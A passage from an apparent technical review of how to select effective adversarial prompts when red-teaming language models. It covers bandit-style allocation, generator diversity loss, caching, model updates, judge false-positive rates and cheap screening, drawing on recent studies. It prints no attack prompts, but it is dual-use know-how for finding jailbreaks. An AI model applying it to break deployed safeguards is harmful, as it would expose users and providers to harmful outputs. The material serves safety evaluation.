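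The second bound gives no protection in the data-poor regime. When T is smaller than n, the exponent is smaller than c × ε², so for ε = 0.1 and c near 1, the bound on the probability of misranking is above 99%. B3 spends a larger budget mainly on more candidates, so the average number of evaluations per candidate hardly changes and the worst-case risk of misranking does not go down. Hwang and Park's main theorem combines the two bounds using the larger exponent. It should use the smaller one, because the total error is at most the sum of the two probabilities, and the smaller exponent determines how fast that sum falls. The combined bound is therefore as weak as the second bound. Their bound on simple regret has the same limitation because it contains the term √(n/T), which is above 1 whenever T is below n.

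B3 may still perform well, but the case for it rests on experiments. Hwang and Park used a *New Yorker* contest with 5,513 captions, a budget of up to 10,000 evaluations and 1,000 repetitions. The captions' true scores spanned about 0.53. To separate the two kinds of error, they tested one setting in which each evaluation returned the true score exactly and two in which they added normally distributed noise, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5.

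Without noise, a method can fail only by leaving out the good captions. Uniform allocation had the lowest regret in this setting because it evaluates the most captions, and B3 came close. As the noise increased, misranking became the main source of error, and uniform allocation did worse than B3, which continued to do well. B3 also did well when the evaluations returned only 0 or 1, with the caption's score as the probability of a 1. Based on these results, Hwang and Park recommend methods that cover many candidates when results are stable, methods that distinguish well between candidates when results are noisy, and B3 when the tester does not know which to expect.

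Hwang and Park also tested pools small enough to evaluate fully. With 128 captions and 896 evaluations, the average regret was 0.049 for B3, 0.052 for standard sequential halving and 0.099 for BSH. Sequential halving had the advantage of being given the budget in advance. When they changed its schedule so that evaluations grew by a factor of 1.7 per round instead of 2, its regret fell to 0.045. B3 could probably improve as well, because the current version ignores a candidate's earlier results each time the candidate moves up.

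Captions are an easier test than adversarial prompts. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time produces 0-or-1 verdicts with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is close to the middle noise setting. But its success rate is only 0.05 higher than a useless prompt's, while the gap between the best and worst captions was more than ten times larger.

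## Which assumptions about the generator fail in practice?

The theory for large pools treats the generator as a fixed reservoir. It assumes that each new candidate's success probability is drawn independently from one distribution, and that each evaluation of that candidate is an independent trial with that probability. Some methods also assume a particular shape for the distribution. In practice, generators repeat candidates and adapt to earlier results, and targets may return stored answers or change without notice.

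### The shape of the reservoir

Carpentier and Valko's SiRI algorithm uses the reservoir exponent β to set how many candidates to draw. A tester with 1,000 evaluations who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3 will draw about 32 candidates instead of 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best of those 32 is typically 0.31 below the generator's maximum, compared with 0.10 for the best of 1,000.

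Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a shape to real attack results. Their method, SABER, assumes that success probabilities vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. A small a puts many probabilities near 0, a small b puts many near 1, and the mean is a/(a + b). The share of goals on which all K attempts fail is then

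Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + K) / (Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + K))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For large K this is close to a constant times K^(−a). The reason is that K attempts usually all fail only on goals whose success probability is below about 1/K, and under a Beta distribution the share of such goals shrinks in proportion to K^(−a).

Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two targets with two judges, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals in all 12 combinations to establish the true success rates. From only 100 attempts per goal, SABER predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which computes 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ from each goal's observed success rate p and the number of attempts K, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a goal with no success in 100 attempts will never have one.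 SABER instead estimates the share of goals with no success in 1,000 attempts by multiplying the share with none in 100 by (100/1,000)^a. If 20% of goals have no success in 100 attempts and a = 0.37, SABER predicts that about 8.5% will have none in 1,000.

The exponent a can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attack generator ADV-LLM starts well ahead of text augmentation, which makes random changes to the request, but falls behind by 15 attempts.

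| Attempts per goal (K) | ADV-LLM (a = 0.16, b = 0.44) | Text augmentation (a = 0.37, b = 2.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from the fitted model | 27% | 15% |
| 15, from the fitted model | 52% | 56% |
| 200, measured | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000, measured | 75.2% | 92.6% |

A tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of the failures in place for ADV-LLM but only 43% for text augmentation.

The Beta distribution passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many goals had success rates close to 0 or 1. SABER also underestimates risk more often than it overestimates it, and Feng and colleagues do not yet know why. One possible problem is that a Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100% with more attempts. They describe a variant in which a share π of the goals never succeeds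 and the rate levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from 100 attempts per goal, because a goal with p = 0.001 fails all 100 of them 90% of the time but has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

The targets in these tests were also fairly easy. The average success rate of a single attempt ranged from 3% to 68% across the fitted models and was mostly above the highest rate Franco measured on newer models. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost.

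### Candidates for the same goal

SABER describes variation between goals, but selecting a prompt depends on variation between the candidates for one goal, which cannot be estimated from SABER's data. The model treats each attempt as a new prompt evaluated once, so it cannot distinguish a goal on which every prompt works 3% of the time from one on which 3 prompts in 100 always work.

A tester can fit the same model to the candidates for one goal by evaluating each of them several times. In a simulation with a = 0.4, b = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 goals. If candidates vary in a similar way, a pilot study should also evaluate many of them a few times each. However, the K^(−a) law depends on the lower end of the distribution, while selection depends on the upper end. The share of a Beta distribution within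 ε of 1 is roughly proportional to ε^b, so b plays the role of β. A fit can therefore accurately predict success within 1,000 attempts and still be wrong about the best prompts.

Even a crude pilot can rule out some distributions of success rates across candidates. Suppose 200 candidates are evaluated 10 times each, with an overall success rate of 3%. If every candidate had a 3% success rate, about 53 would succeed at least once, but usually no more than one would succeed three times or more. If one candidate in ten had a 30% success rate and the rest never worked, only about 19 would succeed at least once, and about 12 of those would succeed at least three times. When the results fit no simple distribution, the tester can use ISHA or bracketing, which do not require one.

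In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study a distribution closer to the one that matters for selection. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, so the variation within each question is between candidates for the same goal. They aimed to forecast the highest success probability in a large set of prompts from a small sample of that set.

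The Gumbel-tail method converts each prompt's success probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types of distribution that the maximum of a large sample can approach. For example, if 1 prompt in 100 has p above 0.01 and 1 in 1,000 has p above 0.05, the line predicts that 1 in 10,000 will have p above 0.14 and 1 in 100,000 will have p above 0.28. The line always approaches p = 1 if extended far enough, and its slope has the role of β. Ten scores give little evidence of whether the success probabilities of a generator's prompts level off at 0.3, or whether one prompt in 50,000 is far better than the rest.

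In the main experiment, p was the probability that the target would give one specific harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. Its error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the maximum 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

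In a smaller experiment, closer to ordinary red-teaming, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question. They counted a response as a success if it contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest success rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But with only about 100 responses per prompt, the highest of 10,000 observed rates is partly luck, and the experiment still took at least a million responses per question. With ten evaluations per prompt and success rates of 1%, the ten highest scores would be mostly noise. The method also needs at least ten candidates that have succeeded, because a rate of zero has no finite score.

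Forecasts like these can help a tester choose a generator. Jones and colleagues compared many prompts from a cheap model with fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

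*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to measure very small success probabilities. The method samples from an altered copy of the target that refuses less often, then weights each harmful response by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the altered copy. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses and matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

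Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plain harmful requests. Olmo 3 7B never gave a harmful response to 82% of the requests, Phi-4 to 73%, Qwen2.5 7B to 36% and Llama 3.1 8B to 26%. Each goal had only one prompt, so these are shares of goals. They do not prove that any p is zero, because 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with any p up to about 0.0003.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewordings adversarial. The probability of a harmful response often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the most successful rewording. Selection can therefore help even among candidates that mean the same thing. But comparing an original with the best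 of its 25 rewordings does not show how the other rewordings are distributed, and the share of adversarial prompts that never succeed on a given goal remains largely unmeasured.

In another test, Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but because the split was random, nearly every goal had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence for forecasts about new wordings of familiar goals than for forecasts about new goals.

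### Copies and near-copies

If 1% of prompts are strong, 299 draws give a 95% chance of at least one strong prompt only when each draw is a separate chance. Trained generators often provide fewer than 299 separate chances. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards only success, because the generator can then earn the most by writing its single most successful prompt every time. It proposes training the generator to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that several good prompts stay in use.

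That remedy may not be enough. In the experiments in *Active Attacks* (2025), generators trained this way still settled on a few easy-to-find kinds of prompt, and several other methods ended up producing prompts in a single category of harm. The paper's own method reached 6 of 11 categories.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety a generator loses during training. A 14-billion-parameter generator wrote prompts against a smaller target and learned from its successes, and the target in turn trained on the generator's attacks. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained generator's in the three runs, while the success rate of a first attempt against the original target had risen by 58 to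 81 percentage points.

Variety fell by nearly 40%, which is still far from complete collapse. In two of the three runs it first rose, to 141% and 166% of its starting value, so a check after a few updates would have missed the decline. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable, although the three runs agree closely.

A generator can repeat prompts and still make independent draws. If it keeps drawing at random from the same 30 prompts, its reservoir is the distribution over those 30, and the theory applies to it. But the tester probably estimated q from other goals or an earlier version of the generator, so the estimate may not hold for these 30. If each of the 30 had a 1% chance of being strong, there is a 74% chance that none is, in which case further draws will not find a strong prompt.

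The same arithmetic applies to a batch of 300 prompts that consists of 30 groups of ten near-copies. If the prompts in a group all have the same success probability, the chance of at least one strong prompt is 26% instead of 95%. When the copies are only partly alike, the chance is somewhere in between. For estimating the generator's average success rate, the effective number of candidates is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

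where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between success probabilities within a group. With n = 300 and m = 10, this is 30 if r = 1 and 107 if r = 0.2.

Copies of a strong prompt make it harder to lose, because sequential halving has to drop all of them before the prompt is gone. But copies also mean that the tester covers fewer different prompts and divides the evidence about each one among its copies. Merging exact copies and pooling their results fixes the divided evidence without extra evaluations.

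Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Tava counts two prompts as near-duplicates if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But Angell and colleagues tested rewordings that had nearly the same meaning and very different success probabilities, so a tester who keeps one prompt from each cluster may discard the only one that works. It is safer to evaluate a few prompts from each cluster and check how much their results agree before merging any.

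Counting the matching pairs in a batch is a quick way to check for repetition. If a generator chooses at random among d equally likely prompts, a batch of n contains about n(n − 1)/(2d) matching pairs. A batch of 300 has 44,850 pairs, so 450 matches suggest that d is only about 100. When some prompts are much more common than others, the estimate mostly reflects the common ones.

Changing the training can also help. In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the reward included a term that favoured prompts unlike a set of reference attacks. Success fell slightly on the kinds of goal used in training but rose on other kinds, and the successful prompts were more varied than those of the untrained model. With some settings, however, the term made training collapse for no clear reason.

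### Generators that learn from earlier results

SiRI, ISHA, bracketing and Box Thirding all assume that late candidates come from the same distribution as early ones. In Tava's three runs, the typical success rate rose from about 4% in the first few updates to about 40% in the last few. An estimate of the reservoir from the first batch would have been badly out of date by the end, and a tester who had used up the budget on early candidates would have missed the better ones.

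Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause of the narrowing. Variety fell faster when the target stayed fixed. After 12 updates it was at 50% of its starting value, compared with 89% when the target also learned. This is evidence against the explanation that the target learned to block most attacks and left the generator with only a few that worked. Halving the generator's learning rate made little difference. The results suggest that the reward for success caused the narrowing, though each version was run only once.

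The follow-up also shows how new candidates depend on earlier results. Tava compared each prompt with its nearest neighbour in the previous batch for the same goal. Prompts succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when that neighbour had succeeded than when it had failed. Successful prompts were also more alike than the batch as a whole, so training on them moved the next batch towards one region. Selection methods that treat each candidate as an independent draw ignore this dependence, but methods that share information between similar prompts, such as TRIPLE-GSE, can use it.

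*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to model a moving reservoir. It describes a system that searches for better training programs, antibodies and molecules, and compares the system's generator to the reservoir in a bandit problem with unlimited arms. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, values each candidate at its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The quantity κ is the probability that the generator, given the current search history, produces a candidate whose value is within ζ of the best it can reach. If κ = 0.01, the tester needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of one such candidate, as with a fixed share q of strong prompts, but κ can change at every step.

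The system favours candidates with high values, and a parameter η controls how strongly. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the value of the candidate it picks falls short of the best by no more than

ζ + (1/η) × log(1/(ρκ))

so a drop in κ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6/η to the possible shortfall. Yu and colleagues combine this with two other losses to bound the average regret. One is the discovery gap, the loss from not yet being able to generate anything close to the best design. The other is the usual cost of learning which of the reachable candidates are good.

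These losses are harder to separate for language models than the formula suggests. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability, so strictly it can always reach the best prompt and the discovery gap is zero. If the generator has in effect stopped producing a useful kind of prompt, the only sign is a very small κ. But κ depends on predicted values, so it can look acceptable when the predictions are wrong. A red-teamer can check the generator more directly by evaluating a fresh sample from each version and recording the share of prompts that exceed a chosen success rate.

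Some generators change less than they appear to. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compared the prompts from each step of several optimising methods with the first prompt, allowing 50 responses to each. Only one method consistently produced better prompts as it went on, though another did so to a lesser extent. Much of the other methods' apparent progress came from having more attempts. A tester can check whether the reservoir is improving by making the same comparison, with equal numbers of responses at every step.

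If the generator is being trained during the search, the simplest solution is to freeze it for each batch. The draws within a batch then come from one distribution, so the tester can apply sequential halving to the batch and carry the best few candidates forward. The tester can also save part of the budget for later batches, when the generator has improved, and include some draws from the untrained generator to protect against the loss of variety.

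### Repeats that are not independent

The error bounds for sequential halving, successive rejects and the UCB rules, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, all assume that repeated evaluations of a candidate are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a success rate for the best of 100 responses does not estimate p. If half of the goals have at least one success in 100 attempts, p could be 0.7% for every goal, or it could be 100% for half of the goals and 0% for the rest.

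Repeated evaluations of the same prompt are close to worthless at temperature 0. The target in Tava's experiments ran at this setting, so a prompt either worked or did not, apart from the small instabilities that Larsen found. A tester should then evaluate each candidate once and use the rest of the budget on new ones. But the result may not carry over to a deployed model that samples at random. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it produced one response per request at temperature 0, and to 74% when it produced 10,000 per request at temperature 1. The number of attempts explains much of that difference, but a tester who only uses temperature 0 cannot see it.

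Caching has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Some services store responses and return the same one when a prompt is repeated. In the earlier pool of 64 candidates, one has p = 0.30, three have p = 0.20 and sixty have p = 0.05. If the first response to each prompt comes back ten times, about four candidates will appear to succeed ten times out of ten, and on average three of those will be weak ones. Sequential halving would count these repeated responses as overwhelming evidence that the candidates are strong.

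Partial dependence between repeated results also reduces the information they provide. If their correlation is r, then s evaluations provide only as much information as s/(1 + (s − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 60 evaluations are equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones.

Testers can check for stored responses before they analyse results. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) confirmed that every combination of model, prompt and temperature had exactly 100 separate samples, with no duplicated or reused generations, before estimating failure rates from them. Identical long answers at a high temperature almost always come from a reused response, but identical refusals are weak evidence of caching because models often refuse in the same few words. Testers who find reused responses can turn caching off, if the service allows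 it, or count all the copies as one evaluation.

### Targets that change

A prompt's success probability can also change if the target changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure among the reasons providers change a model, often without notice. The instructions given to a model can change too. In three incidents in 2025, a bad update or a rogue employee altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X.

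*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often the models behind APIs change. The study checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months, each time requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model gave to the options. A large and unusual difference between two neighbouring sets of 24 checks counted as a suspected change. Of the 37 suspected changes, found at 29 endpoints, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. Nobody could confirm the changes independently. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

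At that rate, an endpoint changes about once in 90 weeks. It will usually stay the same during a campaign that lasts a few days, but it may well change while a regression test is in use for a year.

Checks of this kind need access to the model's probabilities, which many providers do not offer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces a method that needs only the model's replies. It looks for inputs on which the model is close to switching between two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can shift which one it gives. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives and was tested on 131 endpoints. Both approaches may miss a new safeguard, because a filter that blocks only harmful requests does not affect the replies to harmless test inputs.

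An unnoticed change in the target harms some selection rules more than others. In sequential halving, all the survivors have had the same number of evaluations, so after a change between rounds, their averages mix old and new results in the same proportions, and no candidate gains from having been tested earlier. With the UCB rules, or when new candidates arrive throughout the search, early candidates may have most of their results from the old target. For example, a prompt with p = 0.30 on 100 early evaluations and p = 0.10 on 20 later ones has an expected average of 0.27. It would beat a new prompt with p = 0.20, even though the new prompt's p is twice as high on the current target.

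Old results can still be somewhat useful after a change. In Tava's follow-up, prompts close to earlier successes continued to do better after the target had trained on successful attacks. But the tester needs to know that a change has happened, and the most direct check is to rerun a few reference prompts at regular intervals among the ordinary evaluations. If a reference prompt's success probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, 50 evaluations before the change and 50 after would show about 15 and 5 successes, a difference of 2.6 standard errors. Detecting smaller changes takes more evaluations or several reference prompts, and prompts that almost never succeed are useless for this because their success rates can hardly fall.

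## How do judge errors and cheap screening change the choice?

Judges make mistakes, but the calculations so far have assumed that every verdict is correct. From here on, p denotes the probability that an expert would rule a response successful. The tester usually sees only the judge's verdicts, and may also choose which candidates to evaluate using a score that takes even fewer resources to compute.

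### What the judge's errors do to the ranking

Two numbers describe a judge that gives verdicts of 0 or 1. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it marks as successes. A candidate's measured success rate is therefore

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where the first term counts the real successes that the judge recognises and the second counts the failures that it lets through. The same expression can be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, which is a straight line in p. If TPR is larger than FPR and both are the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest p also has the highest measured rate, so the ranking survives.

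Judge errors shrink a true gap of Δ between two prompts to a measured gap of (TPR − FPR) × Δ. The number of evaluations needed to detect a gap grows roughly in proportion to one over its square, so judge errors multiply the evaluations needed for a comparison by about 1/(TPR − FPR)². With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, every gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a comparison needs about 2.8 times as many evaluations.

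That factor is right for candidates that succeed about half the time but far too low for rare successes, because false positives also add noise. With a perfect judge, telling p = 0.01 from p = 0.02 with 95% reliability takes about 800 evaluations per candidate. With the judge above, the measured success rates are 30.6% and 31.2%, and the comparison takes about 32,000 evaluations per candidate, 40 times as many. A judge that missed 40% of real successes but never marked a failure as a success would have the same TPR − FPR of 0.6 and would need only about 1,300. False positives therefore matter much more than misses when successes are rare.

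Judge errors weaken the rules for large pools in the same way. In the earlier pool of strong prompts with p = 0.4 and weak ones with p = 0.02, Chandrasekaran and Karp's likelihood-ratio rule could accept a prompt after three successes. This judge raises the observed success rates to 0.54 and 0.31, so each success is much weaker evidence and the rule needs at least 14 successes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with the same two rates to show how far a raw score can mislead. It overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above that. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

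p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction changes the reported rate but not the choice, because it subtracts the same number from every candidate's score and divides by the same number. It also needs good estimates of TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses. To estimate a true rate of 1% to within one percentage point, a tester would have to know the FPR to within about 0.6 points, which takes roughly 22,000 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues reduce the labelling by taking a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of response contributes most to the uncertainty, which is nearly always the failures when a red-teamer's successes are rare.

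Judge errors do more harm when their rates differ between candidates. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes from both prompt A and prompt B. Prompt A has p = 0.10 and an FPR of 0.05, while prompt B has p = 0.05 but draws wordy, half-compliant answers that raise the FPR to 0.15. The measured success rates are 13.5% for A and 18.75% for B. B will usually look better after 100 evaluations of each prompt and almost always after 1,000, so a larger budget makes the tester more likely to choose the worse prompt.

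A small difference in FPR between two prompts can hide a difference in p. With an FPR of around 0.3, a prompt with p = 0.01 has the same measured success rate as one with p = 0.02 if its FPR is 0.6 percentage points higher.

### When most positives are wrong

A tester who reads through the successes that a judge has flagged wants to know how many are real. That share is the judge's precision:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

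Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive this for red-team scorers after their own testing tool reported many successful attacks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They put the simple pattern-matching scorers that come with most red-teaming tools at a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3, though these are working figures rather than measurements.

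| True success probability p | Precision at TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.42% (lowest persuasion rate in Franco's study) | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 8.75% (highest rate in Franco's study) | 22% |
| 50% | 75% |

At p = 1%, 1,000 evaluations produce about 9 true positives and 297 false ones. The judge would need an FPR below 1% for half of its positives to be real. At the same p, if human reviewers recognise 95% of real successes but also mark 2% of failures as successes, only about a third of their positives are real.

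Noumi and colleagues recommend a second judge that checks only what the first one passed. If the judges' errors are independent, their TPRs multiply, and so do their FPRs. A second judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.1 gives a combined TPR of 0.765 and a combined FPR of 0.03. At p = 5%, this raises precision from 14% to 57% and requires one extra verdict per flagged response. The pair also ranks candidates better. The comparison of p = 0.01 with p = 0.02 takes about 3,900 evaluations per candidate instead of 32,000, even though the pair misses more real successes than the first judge alone.

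Independence is a strong condition, because two judges from the same model family tend to fail on the same responses even when they are given different instructions. If the second judge always repeats the first one's mistakes, it adds nothing. Noumi and colleagues therefore want the second judge to differ in something that matters, such as the provider or the kind of evidence it uses.

They also found that testing tools often record a response as a failed attack when the scorer could not evaluate it, for example because the provider blocked it or the call returned an error. Providers are more likely to block a response when the attack is working, so this practice hides real successes and can reverse a ranking. If prompt A has p = 0.10 and prompt B has p = 0.07, and a filter blocks half of A's successes but none of B's, then A appears to have a rate of 0.05 and ranks below B. Noumi and colleagues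 keep "unscoreable" as a separate outcome, so the tester can see which candidates have many such results. Whether a blocked answer should count as a success depends on whether the filter is part of the system under test.

### Human labels on adversarial responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence on how judges behave with real attacks. The researchers used 100 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to test five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% on whether the response was harmful. The labels measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would not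 work in practice can still count as harmful.

People labelled only the responses that an automatic judge, a model fine-tuned for the StrongREJECT benchmark, had already marked as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from level 1 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 must then hold at least 40% of the total, which rules out a harmless share of 22%. If so, nearly four out of five of the automatic judge's positives in the sample were false. The labelling plan partly determined the mix of attacks and targets in the sample, so this figure does not measure the judge's precision in general.

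The researchers then had four other judges classify 2,746 responses, half of them harmful according to the human labels, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the judge JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, they also report the chance that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It was 0.64 for the easiest attack and 0.48 for an attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. Random scores would give 0.5, and changing the cut-off can't make scores this close to random reliable.

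These near-chance results apply only to responses that passed the filter, which had removed nearly all the obvious refusals. Most attempts end in such refusals, and any judge can recognise them. The audit therefore tests how well a second judge can separate the first judge's true positives from its false ones. On a balanced set, TPR − FPR equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 57%, one of the averages the paper gives, means a difference of 0.14. If such a judge were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, adding it as a second stage would raise precision from 22% to about 27%. Noumi and colleagues' example, which has a much better second judge, would imply 71%.

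The four judges also tended to make the same mistakes. For three of them, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed the same. For some goals, the judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with the humans. A panel like Franco's, which requires four of five judges to agree, offers less protection against errors than its size suggests if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

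*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined three shifts that can change a judge's accuracy: a new attack, a new target model and a new kind of goal. Only the first applies when a tester picks among candidates for one goal against one target. Judge accuracy differed considerably between attacks, and these differences varied from one target to the next, so a correction learned on one model may not fit another. However, the paper compared whole attack methods. Two prompts from the same generator may draw more similar answers, and nobody has yet measured how much a judge's error rates differ between them.

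Repeated sampling makes false positives accumulate. If a judge mistakes one in 1,000 failed responses for a success, a method that takes 100 responses per goal has a 10% chance of at least one false success on a goal where nothing ever works. With 10,000 responses, the limit for one method in the audit, a false success is almost certain. Sampling 392 responses, as in the Llama 2 comparison, therefore makes rare judge errors more likely to appear, along with rare successes. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method that samples most heavily had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

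That correction is rough because it treats a goal with one flagged response the same as a goal with twenty, although the goal with twenty is more likely to include a real success. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, a goal with one flagged response has a 22% chance of including a real success, compared with 71% for five and 95% for twelve. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting it. Errors on the same goal probably share a cause, so the true gain from extra flagged responses is smaller. The correction also cannot raise a success rate, because nobody looked for real successes among the responses that the first judge rejected.

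Another of the paper's remedies is to test on goals that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 easiest of the 100 goals raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline reported as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers used the same labels to pick the goals and to score them. Testing only on these goals also leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

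### Discarding candidates with a cheap score

In two-stage screening, a quick proxy scores every candidate, and the tester discards those below a threshold and divides the full evaluations among the rest. The proxy may be a model that predicts success from the prompt's text alone, so discarded candidates need neither a call to the target nor a verdict. It may instead be a quick judge that reads one response, in which case the tester must still call the target for every candidate and avoids only the better judge's verdicts on the discarded ones.

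The benefit of screening can be large. For example, a pool of 1,000 prompts might contain ten strong ones with p = 0.4 and 990 weak ones with p = 0.02. In this example, the proxy's scores follow a bell curve in each group, and strong prompts score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, so a random strong prompt outscores a random weak one 86% of the time. The budget allows 1,000 full evaluations with reliable verdicts.

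| Share of weak prompts kept | Strong prompts kept (recall) | Survivors | Evaluations for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 54 | 18 |
| 10% | 59% | 105 | 9 |
| 20% | 75% | 205 | 4 |
| 50% | 93% | 504 | 1 |

With the 10% threshold, evaluating each surviving prompt nine times and keeping the one with the most successes yields a strong prompt about 99% of the time. The earlier plan, which tested 299 prompts three times each without a proxy, yielded one about 60% of the time.

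Recall, the share of strong candidates that pass the screen, limits how good the final selection can be. A recall of 59% is enough when the pool has ten strong prompts and any of them will do. If the pool had only one strong prompt, the same threshold would reject it 41% of the time. A tester who expects few strong prompts should therefore set a looser threshold, even though this leaves fewer evaluations for each prompt that passes.

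Average recall can also hide which strong prompts the screen loses. A proxy trained on past successes will give high scores to prompts that resemble them. If an unusual prompt has p = 0.9 but gets a low proxy score, it has the same 10% chance of passing as any weak prompt, and second-stage evaluation cannot recover it once it is rejected. The screen then returns a familiar prompt with p = 0.4, and the results give no sign that a better one existed. For the same reason, screening reduces variety, which matters to a tester who wants prompts that work in different ways.

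Checking a small random sample of the rejects can reveal a very bad screen, but showing that a screen is good takes a large sample. With the 10% threshold, the screen rejects about 895 prompts, of which four are strong. A random 100 of them would include none of the four about 62% of the time. Even if the tester could recognise every strong prompt and found none in the sample, the rejects could still include as many as 25.

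A proxy can also work poorly for the final choice, as it did in Kapoor and colleagues' tree searches. It is safer to use the proxy only to narrow the pool and to use the better evaluation for the final ranking.

### Why some human verdicts are necessary

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that no number of cheap verdicts can fully replace the costly ones if the judge's bias may differ between candidates in unknown ways. The paper is about choosing among customer service systems with a language model as the judge, but the mathematics also applies to prompts.

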